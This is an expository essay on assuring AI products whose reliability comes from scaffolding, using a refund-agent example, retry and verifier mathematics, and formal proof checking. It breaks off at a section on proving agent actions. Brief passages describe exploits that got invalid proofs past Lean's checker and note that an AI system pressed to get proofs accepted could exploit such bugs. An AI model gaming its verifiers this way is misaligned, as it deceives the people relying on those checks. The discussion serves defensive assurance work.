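# Assuring AI systems whose reliability comes from the scaffold around the model

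## Models, scaffolds and what it means to assure them

Many products sold as artificial intelligence contain two quite different things. One is a model, a trained network that turns an input into an output; the model behind a chatbot turns text into more text. The other is ordinary software, which controls what text goes into the model and what happens to the text that comes out. Assurance is the work of giving people good grounds for believing that such a product does its job without causing certain kinds of damage. Engineers have done this work for aircraft and power stations for decades. AI products are awkward to assure because the model does the clever work, but the product's dependability often comes from the software around it.

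A model and its scaffold together are usually called a compound AI system, a term that caught on through an essay on the blog of Berkeley's AI research lab. Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues (2024), in *The shift from models to compound AI systems*, defined it as a system that "tackles AI tasks using multiple interacting components", such as repeated calls to a model, a search tool or outside programs. They used "model" to mean a statistical model, such as one that predicts the next piece of a text. They observed that the best results increasingly came from compound systems. Google's AlphaCode 2, for example, wrote up to a million candidate programs for a single problem and then filtered them. Some of their reasons for building this way concerned cost and fresh data, but the most important one for safety is control. They argued that training influences a network but can hardly guarantee that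 it will avoid a given behaviour, whereas a developer can filter its output. They also noted that the extra parts can bring risks, such as unforeseen security problems in a chatbot with a content filter.

The scaffold is everything around the model that shapes its behaviour: prompts, tools, memory, retries, workflow code, and verifiers, which accept or reject a model's output or action. Many engineers call it the harness. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent, a system that pursues a goal by acting and reacting to the results, as a model paired with a harness. The harness has six jobs in this account: it turns raw signals from outside into input the model can read, selects what goes into the prompt, runs the loop of attempts and retries, converts the model's output into real operations, stores the state of the task, and checks or blocks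 the result.

A compound AI system is a model and its scaffold working as one product. This definition is slightly broader than Berkeley's and close to the one in *AI System-to-Model Innovation* from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, which requires at least one model plus other components that handle the data in ways the model did not learn. The boundary between model and scaffold can be unclear. A verifier may itself be a model, but it is part of the scaffold of the model it checks. Work can also move between the scaffold and the model. In CSET's example, the makers of a self-driving car that has to detect objects can train a separate network for each sensor and combine the predictions, or train a single network on all the sensors at once. Only the first design lets an engineer inspect each network's predictions before they are combined.

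In the loosest sense, a standing instruction in a prompt is a scaffold, so nearly every AI product has one. Systems with more elaborate scaffolds are harder to count. Zaharia and colleagues cited figures from the software company Databricks, where 60% of applications built on language models looked up documents and added them to the prompt, and 30% chained several steps together. More recently, for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed the builders of 86 deployed systems between April and November 2025. In 16 of the 20 interviews, the agent followed a workflow that people had laid out in advance. Among the surveyed systems, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and 59% used more than one model, though only 22 respondents answered the question about models. Fourteen of the 20 teams used off-the-shelf models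 without further training. Reliability was the teams' hardest problem, and they dealt with it mostly through system design.

Pan and colleagues started the interviews from their own professional network, and they warn against reading these numbers as fixed rates. The figures are also a year old, so the limits on steps in particular may have loosened since. But the pattern they show, a bought-in model inside a fairly strict workflow, is also what the large vendors were selling at the end of 2026.

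### A refund agent

The example here is an invented online shop whose agent pays refunds to customers, and all its figures are illustrative. Similar products exist. In November 2025, AWS's *Amazon Connect launches Model Context Protocol (MCP) support* (2025) advertised customer-service agents that could look up orders and process refunds with no human involved. That may have been optimistic, since a year later Wheatley (2026) reported in *Amazon Connect Customer aims to fix complex problems now* that the agents had still needed people's help with returns, and that a new release was meant to change this. In that release, the agent verifies the order, confirms that the wrong item arrived, generates a return address and issues the refund. It brings in a person when the sum exceeds a limit the company has approved in advance, or when the case needs human judgement.

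The invented shop works in much the same way. Suppose a customer writes that the headphones in her order arrived with one side not working, and asks for a refund. Workflow code fetches the order record, which lists headphones at $80 and a carrying case at $30, with no earlier refund. The code puts the record, the shop's refund policy and her message into a prompt and calls the model. The model returns a short structured text with an item, an amount and a reason. If it finds that the shop owes nothing, it proposes a refund of zero, which goes through the same steps as any other proposal. No money has moved yet. Guo and colleagues argue more generally that a proposal is not yet an executed action, and that reliability depends on what the harness does between the two.

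The model's first proposal is to refund $110, the price of the whole order, because the headphones are faulty. Ordinary code checks this amount against what the customer paid for the headphones, minus any earlier refund, and against a $200 limit on any single payment. Because $110 is more than the $80 limit for the headphones, the code rejects the proposal and returns it to the model with a one-line explanation.

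The second proposal has the right amount, $80, but the wrong reason, that the customer no longer wants the headphones. It passes the code's check. A second model then reads the policy, the customer's message and the proposal, and judges whether the reason fits the policy. The policy does not cover opened headphones that a customer no longer wants, so this proposal fails too. The third proposal is for $80 because the headphones were faulty on arrival. It passes both checks, and the workflow code sends the payment.

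The scaffold allows two retries, so this was the last attempt. If it had failed, the request would have gone to a member of staff. A valid claim for $600 should always go to staff, because the correct amount is above the ceiling. But the code checks only whether an amount is too high, so a retry that proposed $200 for a $600 claim would pass that check, and the second model would miss the error because it checks only the reason.

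The second check uses a model because code can compare two numbers but cannot easily decide whether "one side dead" counts as a fault under the policy. Pan and colleagues suggest that teams rely on people and models for this sort of checking because customer support and similar work needs judgement that simple rules do not capture. Every team in their interviews that used a model as a judge also used human reviewers, and some sent low-confidence cases to experts while sampling the high-confidence ones at random. The invented shop uses less human review, since its staff see only what the checks reject.

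### Four properties that come apart

People often say that such an agent "works", which can mean at least four different things. Capability is what a system can do when an attempt goes well, and reliability is how often that happens. Pan and colleagues use a 1990 IEEE definition, in which reliability is the chance that a system runs without failing for a given length of time under given conditions. A refund agent sits idle until a customer writes, so it is more natural to measure its reliability per demand (each occasion that calls on the system to act) than over a period of time.

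The gap between capability and reliability can be large. Suppose the model proposes the right refund nine times in ten on a certain kind of request, and its attempts are independent. In ten attempts it will almost certainly be right at least once, which is enough to show capability, but it will be right all ten times only about 35% of the time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treats reliability as something to measure separately, since a more capable system is not automatically more reliable. It covers whether a system behaves the same way on repeated runs, degrades gracefully when conditions change, and can recognise when it is likely to fail, as well as how serious its failures are.

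That last item fits poorly with older engineering usage, which treats the seriousness of failures as a matter of safety. For IEEE, reliability concerns whether a system performs its intended function, and safety concerns whether it causes unintended harm. *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (Leveson, 2003) likewise compares system safety and reliability engineering as different approaches, each suited to different industries and systems. The older usage is more helpful for the refund agent because it allows for a system that does harm by performing its function perfectly.

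Correctness, finally, belongs to a single outcome. A refund is correct if it is the one the shop actually owes.

Now suppose the shop's published policy gives customers 30 days to return faulty goods, but somebody typed 14 into the copy that both models read. A customer reports dead headphones on day 20. The first model proposes a refund of zero, the second finds that the reason fits the policy as typed, and the customer gets nothing. The same thing happens to every customer in her position. The first model is capable of handling these requests, since it would propose the $80 refund if the prompt contained the right number. The system is also reliable if "failure" means departing from the text it has. Measured against the published policy, however, every outcome is incorrect, so the system's reliability on these requests is zero.

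Whether the agent is unsafe depends on which harms count. If the shop worries only about paying out money it does not owe, the typing error has made the agent safer. If the shop also counts withholding money it owes, the agent does harm every time someone demands money they are entitled to. The problem is harder to notice because the agent behaves consistently, so no odd results stand out.

A scaffold can also make an agent safe by stopping it from doing useful work. If the payment ceiling were zero dollars, the agent could not pay any refunds, including wrong ones. Staff would then have to handle every valid claim, and if the queue grew long, they might start approving claims without reading them. Staff would then be making the wrong payments, outside the part of the business described as the AI system.

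### Hazards and assurance cases

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm, and it can arise without any component failing. Suppose the shop also has a returns desk whose refunds are added to the order record only overnight. A customer collects $80 at the desk in the morning and asks the agent for the same $80 in the afternoon. The model reads the record correctly, the code finds no earlier refund, the reason fits the policy, and the shop pays twice. The hazard was the combination of an out-of-date record and an agent that could issue refunds based on it. Testing each part separately would not have revealed this hazard, because each part did what its designers intended. This is why safety engineers try to list hazards before asking about failure rates. The list determines which failures are worth counting, and it also shows what each safeguard is for. The $200 ceiling, for example,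 doesn't prevent double payments but limits the loss from each one.

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated use. When the property is safety, engineers call it a safety case. An assurance case for the refund agent might support the claim that, on written requests about orders from the shop's own website, the agent overpays on fewer than one demand in a thousand. It would include test results, payment logs and a review of the checking code, along with the reasoning that connects them to the claim. Good test results alone are not enough, because a sceptical reader also needs to see why they bear on that claim. The case must define the use as carefully as the property, because evidence from the shop's own orders is weak support for letting the agent handle goods from outside sellers, whose records the shop does not control.

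Suppose the shop has a good case of this kind, but the same model without its scaffold, connected directly to the payment system, would pay a wrong refund on one demand in ten. No shop would accept that, so what exactly has anyone shown to be safe?

One candidate for what is being assured is the particular pairing of model and scaffold. The model alone is ruled out because we assume that the reliability comes from the scaffold. Some of Pan and colleagues' interviews support treating the pair as the thing assured. They found that scaffolds, prompts and tests become fitted to one model's behaviour, and that a newer model can break the workflow, so some teams keep the old model running beside its successor. If this is typical, evidence of reliability applies only to the pair, and replacing either the model or the scaffold puts that evidence in doubt.

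Another candidate is the checks alone. AWS's Greenlight service, announced in December 2026, is built on this idea. Faisal (2026), in *AWS re:Invent*, says that a company writes its rules in plain language, the service converts them into deterministic rules, and an engine outside the agent blocks any action that breaks one. The agent cannot see or change the rules. If this works as described, a rule against payments above $200 should hold whatever model the agent uses, even a very bad one. But a rule like "pay only when the headphones are really broken" is harder to write down, and the shop still depends on the judgement of two models and the customer's word to decide whether they are. So the answer may well differ between hazards, even within a single refund.

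## How retries, votes and verifiers raise reliability, and where the gain stops

Most agents work in several steps, so small error rates compound quickly. Suppose each step succeeds with probability p, the steps fail independently, and a single failure spoils the result. A chain of n steps then succeeds with probability p^n. At p = 0.95, ten steps all succeed only about 60% of the time. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, 2026), a study of an agent that Dastidar's own company sells, gives this example. For a 95% chance that all ten succeed, each step must succeed about 99.5% of the time.

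A scaffold can improve these odds without changing the model. It can ask again, compare several answers, or check an answer before acting on it. For each method, a short calculation shows fairly precisely where the improvement ends.

### Trying again

If each attempt is right with probability p, N independent attempts are all wrong with probability (1 − p)^N. At least one is right with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N, which researchers call coverage. A model that is right half the time reaches 99.9% coverage after ten independent attempts.

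Real coverage grows more slowly because some problems are much harder than others, and retries help a lot only with problems the model sometimes gets right. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, studied Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, on 128 problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH. The model solved an average problem 27% of the time. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts at each would cover 96% of them. Calculated from each problem's own solve rate, coverage is only 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128.

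Coverage also counts a problem as solved if any of the generated answers is right. A refund agent has to pay one particular amount, so its scaffold needs a way to choose among the answers.

### Choosing by vote

The simplest way to combine several answers is to take the most common one. Suppose three independent voters are each right 80% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.8^3 = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8^2 × 0.2 = 0.384, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time.

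By the same calculation, voting can also lower reliability. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, and the wrong votes agree with each other, the majority is right about 35% of the time. Voting favors whichever answer the model gives most often. On MATH, Iyengar found that majority voting stalled near 43% while coverage climbed to 98%. On most of the problems that voting got wrong, the model produced the right answer at least once but gave a wrong one more often, so more votes did not help. A stronger model would score higher than 43%, but voting would still fail on every problem where the model's most common answer is wrong.

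When the right answer is the model's most likely output at every step, voting can keep a very long task free of errors. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested voting on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. The paper's system, MAKER, made a separate call to a small model, gpt-4.1-mini, for every vote on every move. Each call received the strategy, the previous move and the current position, and returned the next move and the resulting position.

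The voting rule was "first to ahead by k": keep sampling until one answer has k more votes than any other. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, it wins with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

Requiring a lead of k votes raises the odds in favour of the right answer to the power k. Meyerson and colleagues saw an error rate of roughly one in a thousand in responses of ordinary length. At that rate, the chance of completing a million moves without a mistake is practically zero with one sample per move, about 35% with a required lead of two votes, and about 99.9% with a lead of three. They chose three, and the system finished without a mistake. The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a task twice as long takes slightly more than twice as much computation.

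They also threw away any answer that was very long or badly formatted instead of repairing it. Answers longer than about 700 tokens (word fragments) were wrong around 10% of the time. Such answers were too rare to change the average error rate much, but bad answers tended to fall on the same steps, where two could outvote a good one.

Several features of the puzzle made this possible. The prompt already contained the strategy, so the model only had to carry it out. The current position and the last move held everything relevant about the past, so each call could start fresh. Answers either matched exactly or did not, so code could count the votes. The error rate stayed steady as the puzzle grew, and it was easy to measure in advance because the right moves were known. Mistakes were also close to independent. When Meyerson and colleagues ran the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps twice, no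 step went wrong both times. Even so, one move in the full run needed 18 rounds of voting. The researchers acknowledge that ordinary code can solve the puzzle, and used the puzzle to test whether a model can execute a long plan.

The method can fail on a much shorter puzzle. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tried the same kind of voting on Checkers Jumping, in which two blocks of pieces swap places along a line. With 11 pieces a side, o4-mini solved the puzzle in 76% of runs, but with 12 a side it succeeded in only 16%, even though the solution takes just 168 moves. The model made almost no errors on most moves, but on a few it was wrong more than half the time. On those moves, (1 − p)/p is greater than one, so requiring a larger lead makes the wrong answer more likely to win. Pushkin and Abbé got further by having the model plan eight moves ahead whenever its first votes disagreed, which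 let it detect moves that led to dead ends.

Refunds look more like Checkers Jumping than Hanoi. The shop could hold a vote on refund amounts, since $80 and $110 are easy to tell apart. But the agent has to interpret a policy, and some claims are much harder than others. If the model misreads a clause once, it may well misread it every time.

### Checking each answer

A verifier judges each answer separately, so it can reject one that the model strongly prefers. Suppose it accepts right answers at rate t and wrong ones at rate f, its false acceptance rate. We can treat the refund agent's two checks as one verifier, with illustrative values of p = 0.90, t = 0.95 and f = 0.20. Of 1,000 first proposals, 900 are right, and the verifier accepts 855 of them. It also accepts 20 of the 100 wrong ones. The shop therefore makes 875 payments, of which 20, or about 2.3%, are wrong.

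The other 125 requests go back to the model. If they are no harder than the first thousand, the next batch of accepted proposals contains the same mixture of right and wrong, and so does the batch after that. The share of accepted answers that are right, the precision of acceptance, is therefore

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

after one attempt or after a thousand. This is a ceiling on how often the system can end with a right answer, and no number of retries can raise it. Retries only reduce the number of requests that end without any accepted answer.

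| Refund agent (illustrative) | Paid correctly | Paid wrongly | Sent to staff | Wrong share of payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, f = 0.20 | 85.5% | 2.0% | 12.5% | 2.3% |
| Three attempts, f = 0.20 | 97.5% | 2.3% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| Three attempts, f = 0.02 | 99.5% | 0.23% | 0.29% | 0.23% |

Two retries cut the share of requests that staff see from one in eight to one in 500. But the agent also makes slightly more wrong payments, because each retry is another chance for a wrong proposal to be accepted. Only a lower false acceptance rate reduces the errors substantially. The shop's assurance case needed fewer than one overpayment per thousand demands. Even with f = 0.02, the agent would meet that target only if fewer than about four in ten of its wrong refunds were too high.

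Writing the ceiling as odds shows what moves it. Among accepted answers, the odds of right against wrong are p/(1 − p) multiplied by t/f. Here the model contributes odds of 9 to 1, and the verifier multiplies them by 4.75. Raising t to 1 would increase that multiplier only to 5, whereas cutting f to a tenth of its current value would multiply the odds by ten. Raising the model's accuracy from 90% to 99% would multiply the odds by eleven if f stayed the same, which a stronger model does not guarantee.

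Iyengar gives the exact probability of ending with a right answer after N attempts. Write a = pt for the chance that an attempt is both right and accepted, and s = pt + (1 − p)f for the chance that it is accepted at all. The first accepted answer comes on attempt k, and is right, with probability (1 − s)^(k − 1) × a. Adding this up over N attempts gives

S_N = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

The first factor is the ceiling, and the second is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one answer. For the refund agent with f = 0.20, three attempts give 0.977 × 0.998, or about 97.5%. Iyengar's proof is for a system that draws all N answers and then picks one of the accepted ones at random. A system that stops at the first accepted answer has the same success rate, because picking at random is equivalent to putting the answers in random order and taking the first accepted one.

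The formula assumes that attempts at the same task are independent and that the verifier only accepts or rejects answers. If the verifier gives scores, the system can instead submit the highest-scoring answer. Reliability is then limited by precision at the top of the scale, which may be higher or lower than the average precision of everything accepted. In Iyengar's data, submitting the answer with the highest combined score from many verifiers solved 86–93% of the 500 problems in MATH-500, against about 81% with judges that accept or reject. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same method solved only about 43%, which was worse than using a single judge once.

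Measured values of t and f vary widely. *Checking the Checkers*, a 2026 review of verifier errors, reports that rule-based checkers of mathematical answers reach a precision of at least 0.99 and accept 86–93% of right answers. Most of their mistakes, according to the review, are rejections of right answers, often because of formatting or notation. Such mistakes do little damage where retrying is easy. The language-model judges in Iyengar's MATH-500 data had the opposite weakness, accepting 93% of right answers but also 51% of wrong ones. A verifier with those rates would leave almost 6% of the refund agent's payments wrong.

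Replacing a lenient judge with a majority vote of several judges raises the ceiling only if it improves t/f, the ratio of the acceptance rate for right answers to the rate for wrong ones. On MATH-500, going from one judge call to nine raised the acceptance of right answers by a factor of 1.026 and of wrong answers by 1.052, because most of the judges accepted many of the wrong answers, and the final success rate barely changed. On GPQA, nine calls cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter, and success rose by 1.2 to 4.8 percentage points, depending on how many answers there were to choose from. A team would have to measure the effect on its own tasks before paying for eight extra calls.

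A verifier can also lower the success rate when there is no second attempt. Iyengar found this with a coding agent that had one attempt at each problem in SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software faults. Submitting whatever the agent produced fixed 32.5% of the faults. Submitting only what a model-based verifier accepted fixed 25.1%, because the verifier rejected some correct repairs and nothing replaced them. The shop has staff who can handle rejected refunds, so those refunds are delayed rather than lost.

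### When a wrong answer costs more than a right one earns

So far, we have assumed that every request is equally hard and every retry is as safe as the first attempt. Early experiments on programming tasks by Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed how much this matters. They used two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, whose original unit tests (small automatic checks of a program) miss many faults. Other researchers had written much more thorough tests for the same tasks. The experiments used the original tests as the verifier and treated the thorough ones as the truth. They drew at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval, and 50 on MBPP.

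Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were wrong more often than those from stronger models. For some weak models, even the programs that passed were right less often than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, the strongest model in the comparison, so these models could never match GPT-4o by retrying, even with unlimited computing power. Much of the effect came from the tasks with the poorest tests.

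Stroebl and colleagues then added a penalty for mistakes. A correct program earned 1 point, a wrong program that passed the tests lost between 0 and 8 points, and giving up scored 0. They shuffled each model's 200 programs a thousand times and recorded the average reward for every limit on the number of attempts. With a penalty of 4 points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in that comparison. With a high enough penalty, it was best to make no attempts at all. The limit of five isn't a general rule, since the study tested models from 2023 and 2024 on short programming exercises, and Stroebl and colleagues note that the right ratio of penalty to reward depends on the application.

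The best limit on attempts is low because a rejection is evidence that the task is hard. A simple model fitted to Llama 3.1 8B illustrates this. In the model, 58% of tasks are easy, with 87% of programs right, and 42% are hard, with 13% right. The tests pass a quarter of all wrong programs. About 16% of the programs accepted at the first attempt are therefore wrong. Most easy tasks are then finished, so the second attempt deals mainly with hard ones, and 42% of the programs accepted are wrong. On the third attempt, the share rises to 58%.

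The refund agent's 2.3% depends on the same assumption. Suppose instead that nine requests in ten are easy, with 98% of proposals right, and one in ten is hard, with 18% right. Average accuracy is still 90%, and the first attempt still leaves 2.3% of payments wrong with f = 0.20. But the error rate is about 14% among proposals accepted at the second attempt and about 40% at the third, so 4.0% of all payments are wrong after three attempts. A shop that tested only its average accuracy would expect 2.3%.

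The shop can use the cost of a mistake to decide when to stop retrying. If a wrong payment costs C times what a right one saves, accepting proposals is worthwhile only while fewer than 1/(1 + C) of them are wrong. If a right payment saves $5 of staff time and a wrong one loses $80, C is 16 and the limit is about 6%. In the mixed case, the shop should therefore send every rejected request straight to staff, even though retries are nearly free and would clear most of the queue.

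### Loops that repair

The refund agent does a little more than draw again. Its code returns a rejected proposal with an explanation, and the model revises it. A revision can fix a wrong proposal, but it can also spoil a right one that the verifier rejected by mistake. For one round of checking and correction, Dastidar writes the new success rate of a step as

p' = p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)cr.

Here f is redefined as the false-alarm rate, the chance that the verifier flags a correct step, which is 1 − t in the earlier notation. The breakage rate b is the chance that "correcting" a flagged correct step damages it. The catch rate c is the chance that the verifier flags a real error, and the fix rate r is the chance that the correction then works. The first term covers correct steps that survive, and the second covers wrong steps that the loop repairs. The loop does harm when it breaks more steps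 than it repairs, which happens when pfb is greater than (1 − p)cr.

The refund agent's verifier with the higher false acceptance rate has c = 0.80 and f = 0.05. If revision fixes half of the wrong answers sent to it and breaks half of the right ones, r and b are both 0.5. One round of revision then raises the success rate of a model that is right 90% of the time to about 91.8%. For a model that is right 99% of the time, the same loop lowers the success rate to about 96.9%, because there are few errors to fix and many right answers to break. The loop lowers the success rate of any model that is right more than about 94% of the time. A model upgrade can therefore make a useful checking loop harmful, even if nobody changes the loop.

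Dastidar measured most of these quantities for Leni, a business agent, on 397 spreadsheet tasks. The verifier used code to recalculate each finished spreadsheet and a small model to compare the result with the instructions. It caught 8 of the 40 errors, and the agent repaired 6 of those. It raised no false alarms on the 357 correct spreadsheets, so the loop carried little risk of spoiling correct work. The loop added 1.5 percentage points to the share of tasks solved. The full system scored 11 points above the bare model, and the other 9.5 came from prompts and the rest of the scaffold. This split is approximate, because the company was testing its own product and took the bare model's score from a public leaderboard instead of a matched run. Still, the loop could add only a little, because the verifier caught just 20% of the errors.

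Loops do worse when a model judges its own work without an external check. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on six sets of reasoning problems. Their new method, in which a model finds the first faulty step and resumes from there, raised accuracy by 20–40% when a perfect verifier identified the wrong answers. When the models had to judge for themselves, existing self-correction methods could break more answers than they fixed, although the new method still produced a slight net gain. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), five rounds of self-checking lowered average accuracy on questions about medical images from 41.2% to 38.6%.

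*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) finds that retraining a model on the errors its verifier catches also has a limit. The errors the verifier can detect become less common with each round, but those it accepts provide no training signal, so they stay as common as before unless the training happens to reduce them. The shop could retrain its model on every rejected refund for a year and still pay twice when a customer has already collected her money at the returns desk, because neither check has ever rejected such a payment.

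## What a passed check establishes

A verifier's false acceptances limit how reliable a system can become through retrying, so it matters what an acceptance means. Some verifiers accept only what follows logically from stated assumptions, while others accept whenever a second model outputs "yes". The table ranks five common kinds of verifier by how much an acceptance establishes.

| Verifier | What an acceptance establishes | What can still be wrong |
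|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | The stated claim follows from the stated axioms and definitions | The statement itself, or a bug in the checker |
| Re-execution by a separate program | Two programs got the same result from the same input | The input, or an error that both programs share |
| Rule on permitted actions | The action is one of those the rule allows | The choice among allowed actions, or the data the rule reads |
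| Test suite | The output behaved correctly in the cases tried | Any other case |
| Model as judge | A model approved the output | Whatever that model tends to miss |

The order isn't strict. A payment limit is much easier to get right than a second program, but it permits many answers where the second program permits only one. Suppose the shop added a second program that calculates each refund from the order record and accepts only that amount. It would catch a $200 proposal on a $600 claim, which the refund agent's amount check lets through. It would still miss the double payment after a visit to the returns desk, because it would read the same out-of-date record.

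Tests and judges give weaker evidence that an answer is right. Many of Stroebl and colleagues' programs passed one set of tests but failed a more thorough one. On MATH-500, acceptance by Iyengar's judges less than doubled the odds that an answer was right.

### Trusting a proof without trusting its author

A formal proof is a list of statements in a precise language. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) credits David Hilbert with the definition in which each statement is either an axiom or a statement B that follows from two earlier ones, A and "A implies B". The last line is the theorem. A program can check the list line by line, and the procedure does not depend on who wrote it. A guessed or even deliberately deceptive proof can use up computing time, but the checker will reject any step that does not follow from earlier lines. People therefore need to trust only the checker,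 which can be small and stay the same for years.

Computer scientists have long relied on the fact that checking an answer can be easier than finding it. In 1989 Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan proposed program checking, which tests each answer as it arrives instead of proving a program right for every input. An earlier method by Rūsiņš Freivalds checks a claimed product C of two large matrices A and B by picking a random vector r of zeros and ones and comparing A(Br) with Cr. This takes far less work than multiplying the matrices again. A wrong product passes each round at most half the time, so its chance of passing 20 independent rounds is less than one in a million.

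A certifying algorithm, a term that Kurt Mehlhorn, Ross McConnell and others introduced in the 2000s, returns evidence along with its answer. Suppose a program reports that the greatest common divisor of 21 and 15 is 3, and adds that 3 = 3 × 15 − 2 × 21. Anyone can confirm that 3 divides both numbers. Any other common divisor must also divide 3 × 15 − 2 × 21, which is 3, so none can be larger. This check proves the answer correct even if the program has many bugs.

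George Necula's proof-carrying code (1997) applied the same division of labour to software from untrusted sources. The producer sends a program with a proof that it is safe to run, and the recipient checks the proof before running the program.

AI has made the arrangement much more useful, because models produce more plausible arguments than anyone has time to read. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) had models write proofs in Lean, software for writing and checking formal mathematics. Their best agent resolved 9 of 353 open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, for a few hundred dollars per problem. A basic agent that alternated between a model's attempt and Lean's check resolved the same problems but cost more on the hardest ones. Retrying works well here because Lean's false acceptance rate is close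 to zero.

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious and describes increasingly strict checks. Blue ticks in the editor show that Lean has accepted a theorem, but they appear even when the proof relies on an unfinished result elsewhere. Listing the theorem's axioms exposes that gap. A further tool reruns the stored proofs through Lean's kernel, the small program that determines whether a proof is accepted, in case other code has added a theorem unchecked. At the strictest level, a trusted person writes the theorem statement in a separate file. A tool named Comparator then builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, isolated from the rest of the computer, and confirms that it proves exactly that statement. Comparator can also run nanoda, a second, independently written checker.

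People found holes at several of these levels in 2026. In *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the security firm Trail of Bits got blue ticks for a nonsensical proof by exploiting a fault in how Lean splits up text, which happens outside the kernel. A worse bug was in the kernel itself. It accepted an invalid "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem, that Ramana Kumar produced with AI assistance, according to the developers' account quoted in a post on the forum Tildes. The developers pushed a fix an hour after receiving a simplified version. According to the release notes for *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the bug could be exploited even through Comparator. The second checker did not have this bug but had a different one, and one carefully built proof could exploit both.

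A proof written in good faith is unlikely to trigger such a bug. But an AI system under strong pressure to get proofs accepted might find one, so it makes sense to use the strict checks on its work. A kernel is a natural candidate for a component that could be perfect, but Lean's has not been perfect so far.

### What Lean checked about Navier–Stokes

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a prize. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem asks whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds growing without bound in a finite time. OpenAI's system proved that it can. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once and reached the proof about 88 hours after the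 first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a proof checker, and verify it. Agents sent 2.7 million messages during this work. No mathematician could have vouched for all of them, but nobody had to, because Lean checked the proof itself.

The theorem concerns a fluid that starts at rest and is acted on by a smooth force, while its energy stays finite. This settles the problem because the proof establishes statements C and D, two of the four versions in the official formulation. The theorem does not cover a fluid with no outside force.

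The Lean check also does not cover the written paper that accompanies the code. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) argues that the Lean version of an estimate in Lemma 8.6 is weaker than the paper's version and has a different proof. This argument deserves some caution because part of the evidence is ChatGPT's agreement with a prompt that had already stated the concern. If the criticism is right, a mathematician who relies on the paper's version of the lemma cannot cite the Lean check to support it. The Lean theorem would still hold, because the kernel checks that the lemmas in the code are strong enough for the final result, whatever the paper contains.

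The gap between paper and code can be much larger. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, some with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, reports that for around 38 of the 290 results with code, the code never states the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but someone who heard that the paper "came with a Lean proof" could easily think that Lean had checked a proof of the conjecture.

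### The specification gap

The specification gap is the difference between what a verifier checks and what people need to be true, and it remains even when the verifier makes no errors.

Fermat's Last Theorem gives an example small enough to work through. The theorem is that for all positive whole numbers a, b and c, and every n of at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Suppose that somebody formalising it writes "for some n" instead of "for every n". The new statement has a two-line proof. If a³ + b³ ≠ c³, then n = 3 works. Otherwise a³ + b³ = c³, so c is larger than both a and b, and

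a⁴ + b⁴ < c·a³ + c·b³ = c⁴,

so n = 4 works. A proof checker would be right to accept this. But a project that reported it as a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem would have proved an exercise instead of a theorem that took mathematicians more than 350 years.

Xena gives an example of a mistake in the other direction. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, so a careless version of the theorem fails at a = b = c = 0 and can have no valid proof. A failed search for a proof may therefore expose a mistake that makes a theorem too strong, but a theorem mistakenly made too weak will be easier to prove than the original.

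The obvious remedy is to read the statement, but that can be a lot of work. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest proofs in mathematics. According to Xena, about 5,600 lines of definitions affect what Axiom's statement means, and nobody is known to have claimed to check the part that defines the sporadic groups, the classification's exceptional cases. Xena describes the proof itself as by far the best evidence that the statement is right. That is reasonable for a long list of exact objects, where most errors would probably make the theorem false and so unprovable, but it is less reassuring where an error could make the theorem easy to prove.

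The refund agent has the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose a customer with faulty headphones swaps two digits of her order number, and the workflow code fetches another customer's order, which includes the same $80 headphones. The model proposes an $80 refund. The amount is within the limit, the reason fits the policy, and the shop sends $80 to the other customer's card. Every check worked as designed, but none compared the person asking with the person who had paid. Replacing the amount check with a formal proof that the refund never exceeds the price would not help, because the proof would hold for this payment too.

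The shop can add a rule that the account making the request must be the one that placed the order. This closes the gap for mistyped numbers but not for stolen accounts, and it also blocks requests from people who received the headphones as a gift.

### From proving answers to proving actions

An agent's output is an action with consequences, so a proof about it must start from a description of what the agent is allowed to do. Two recent systems attempt this in different ways.

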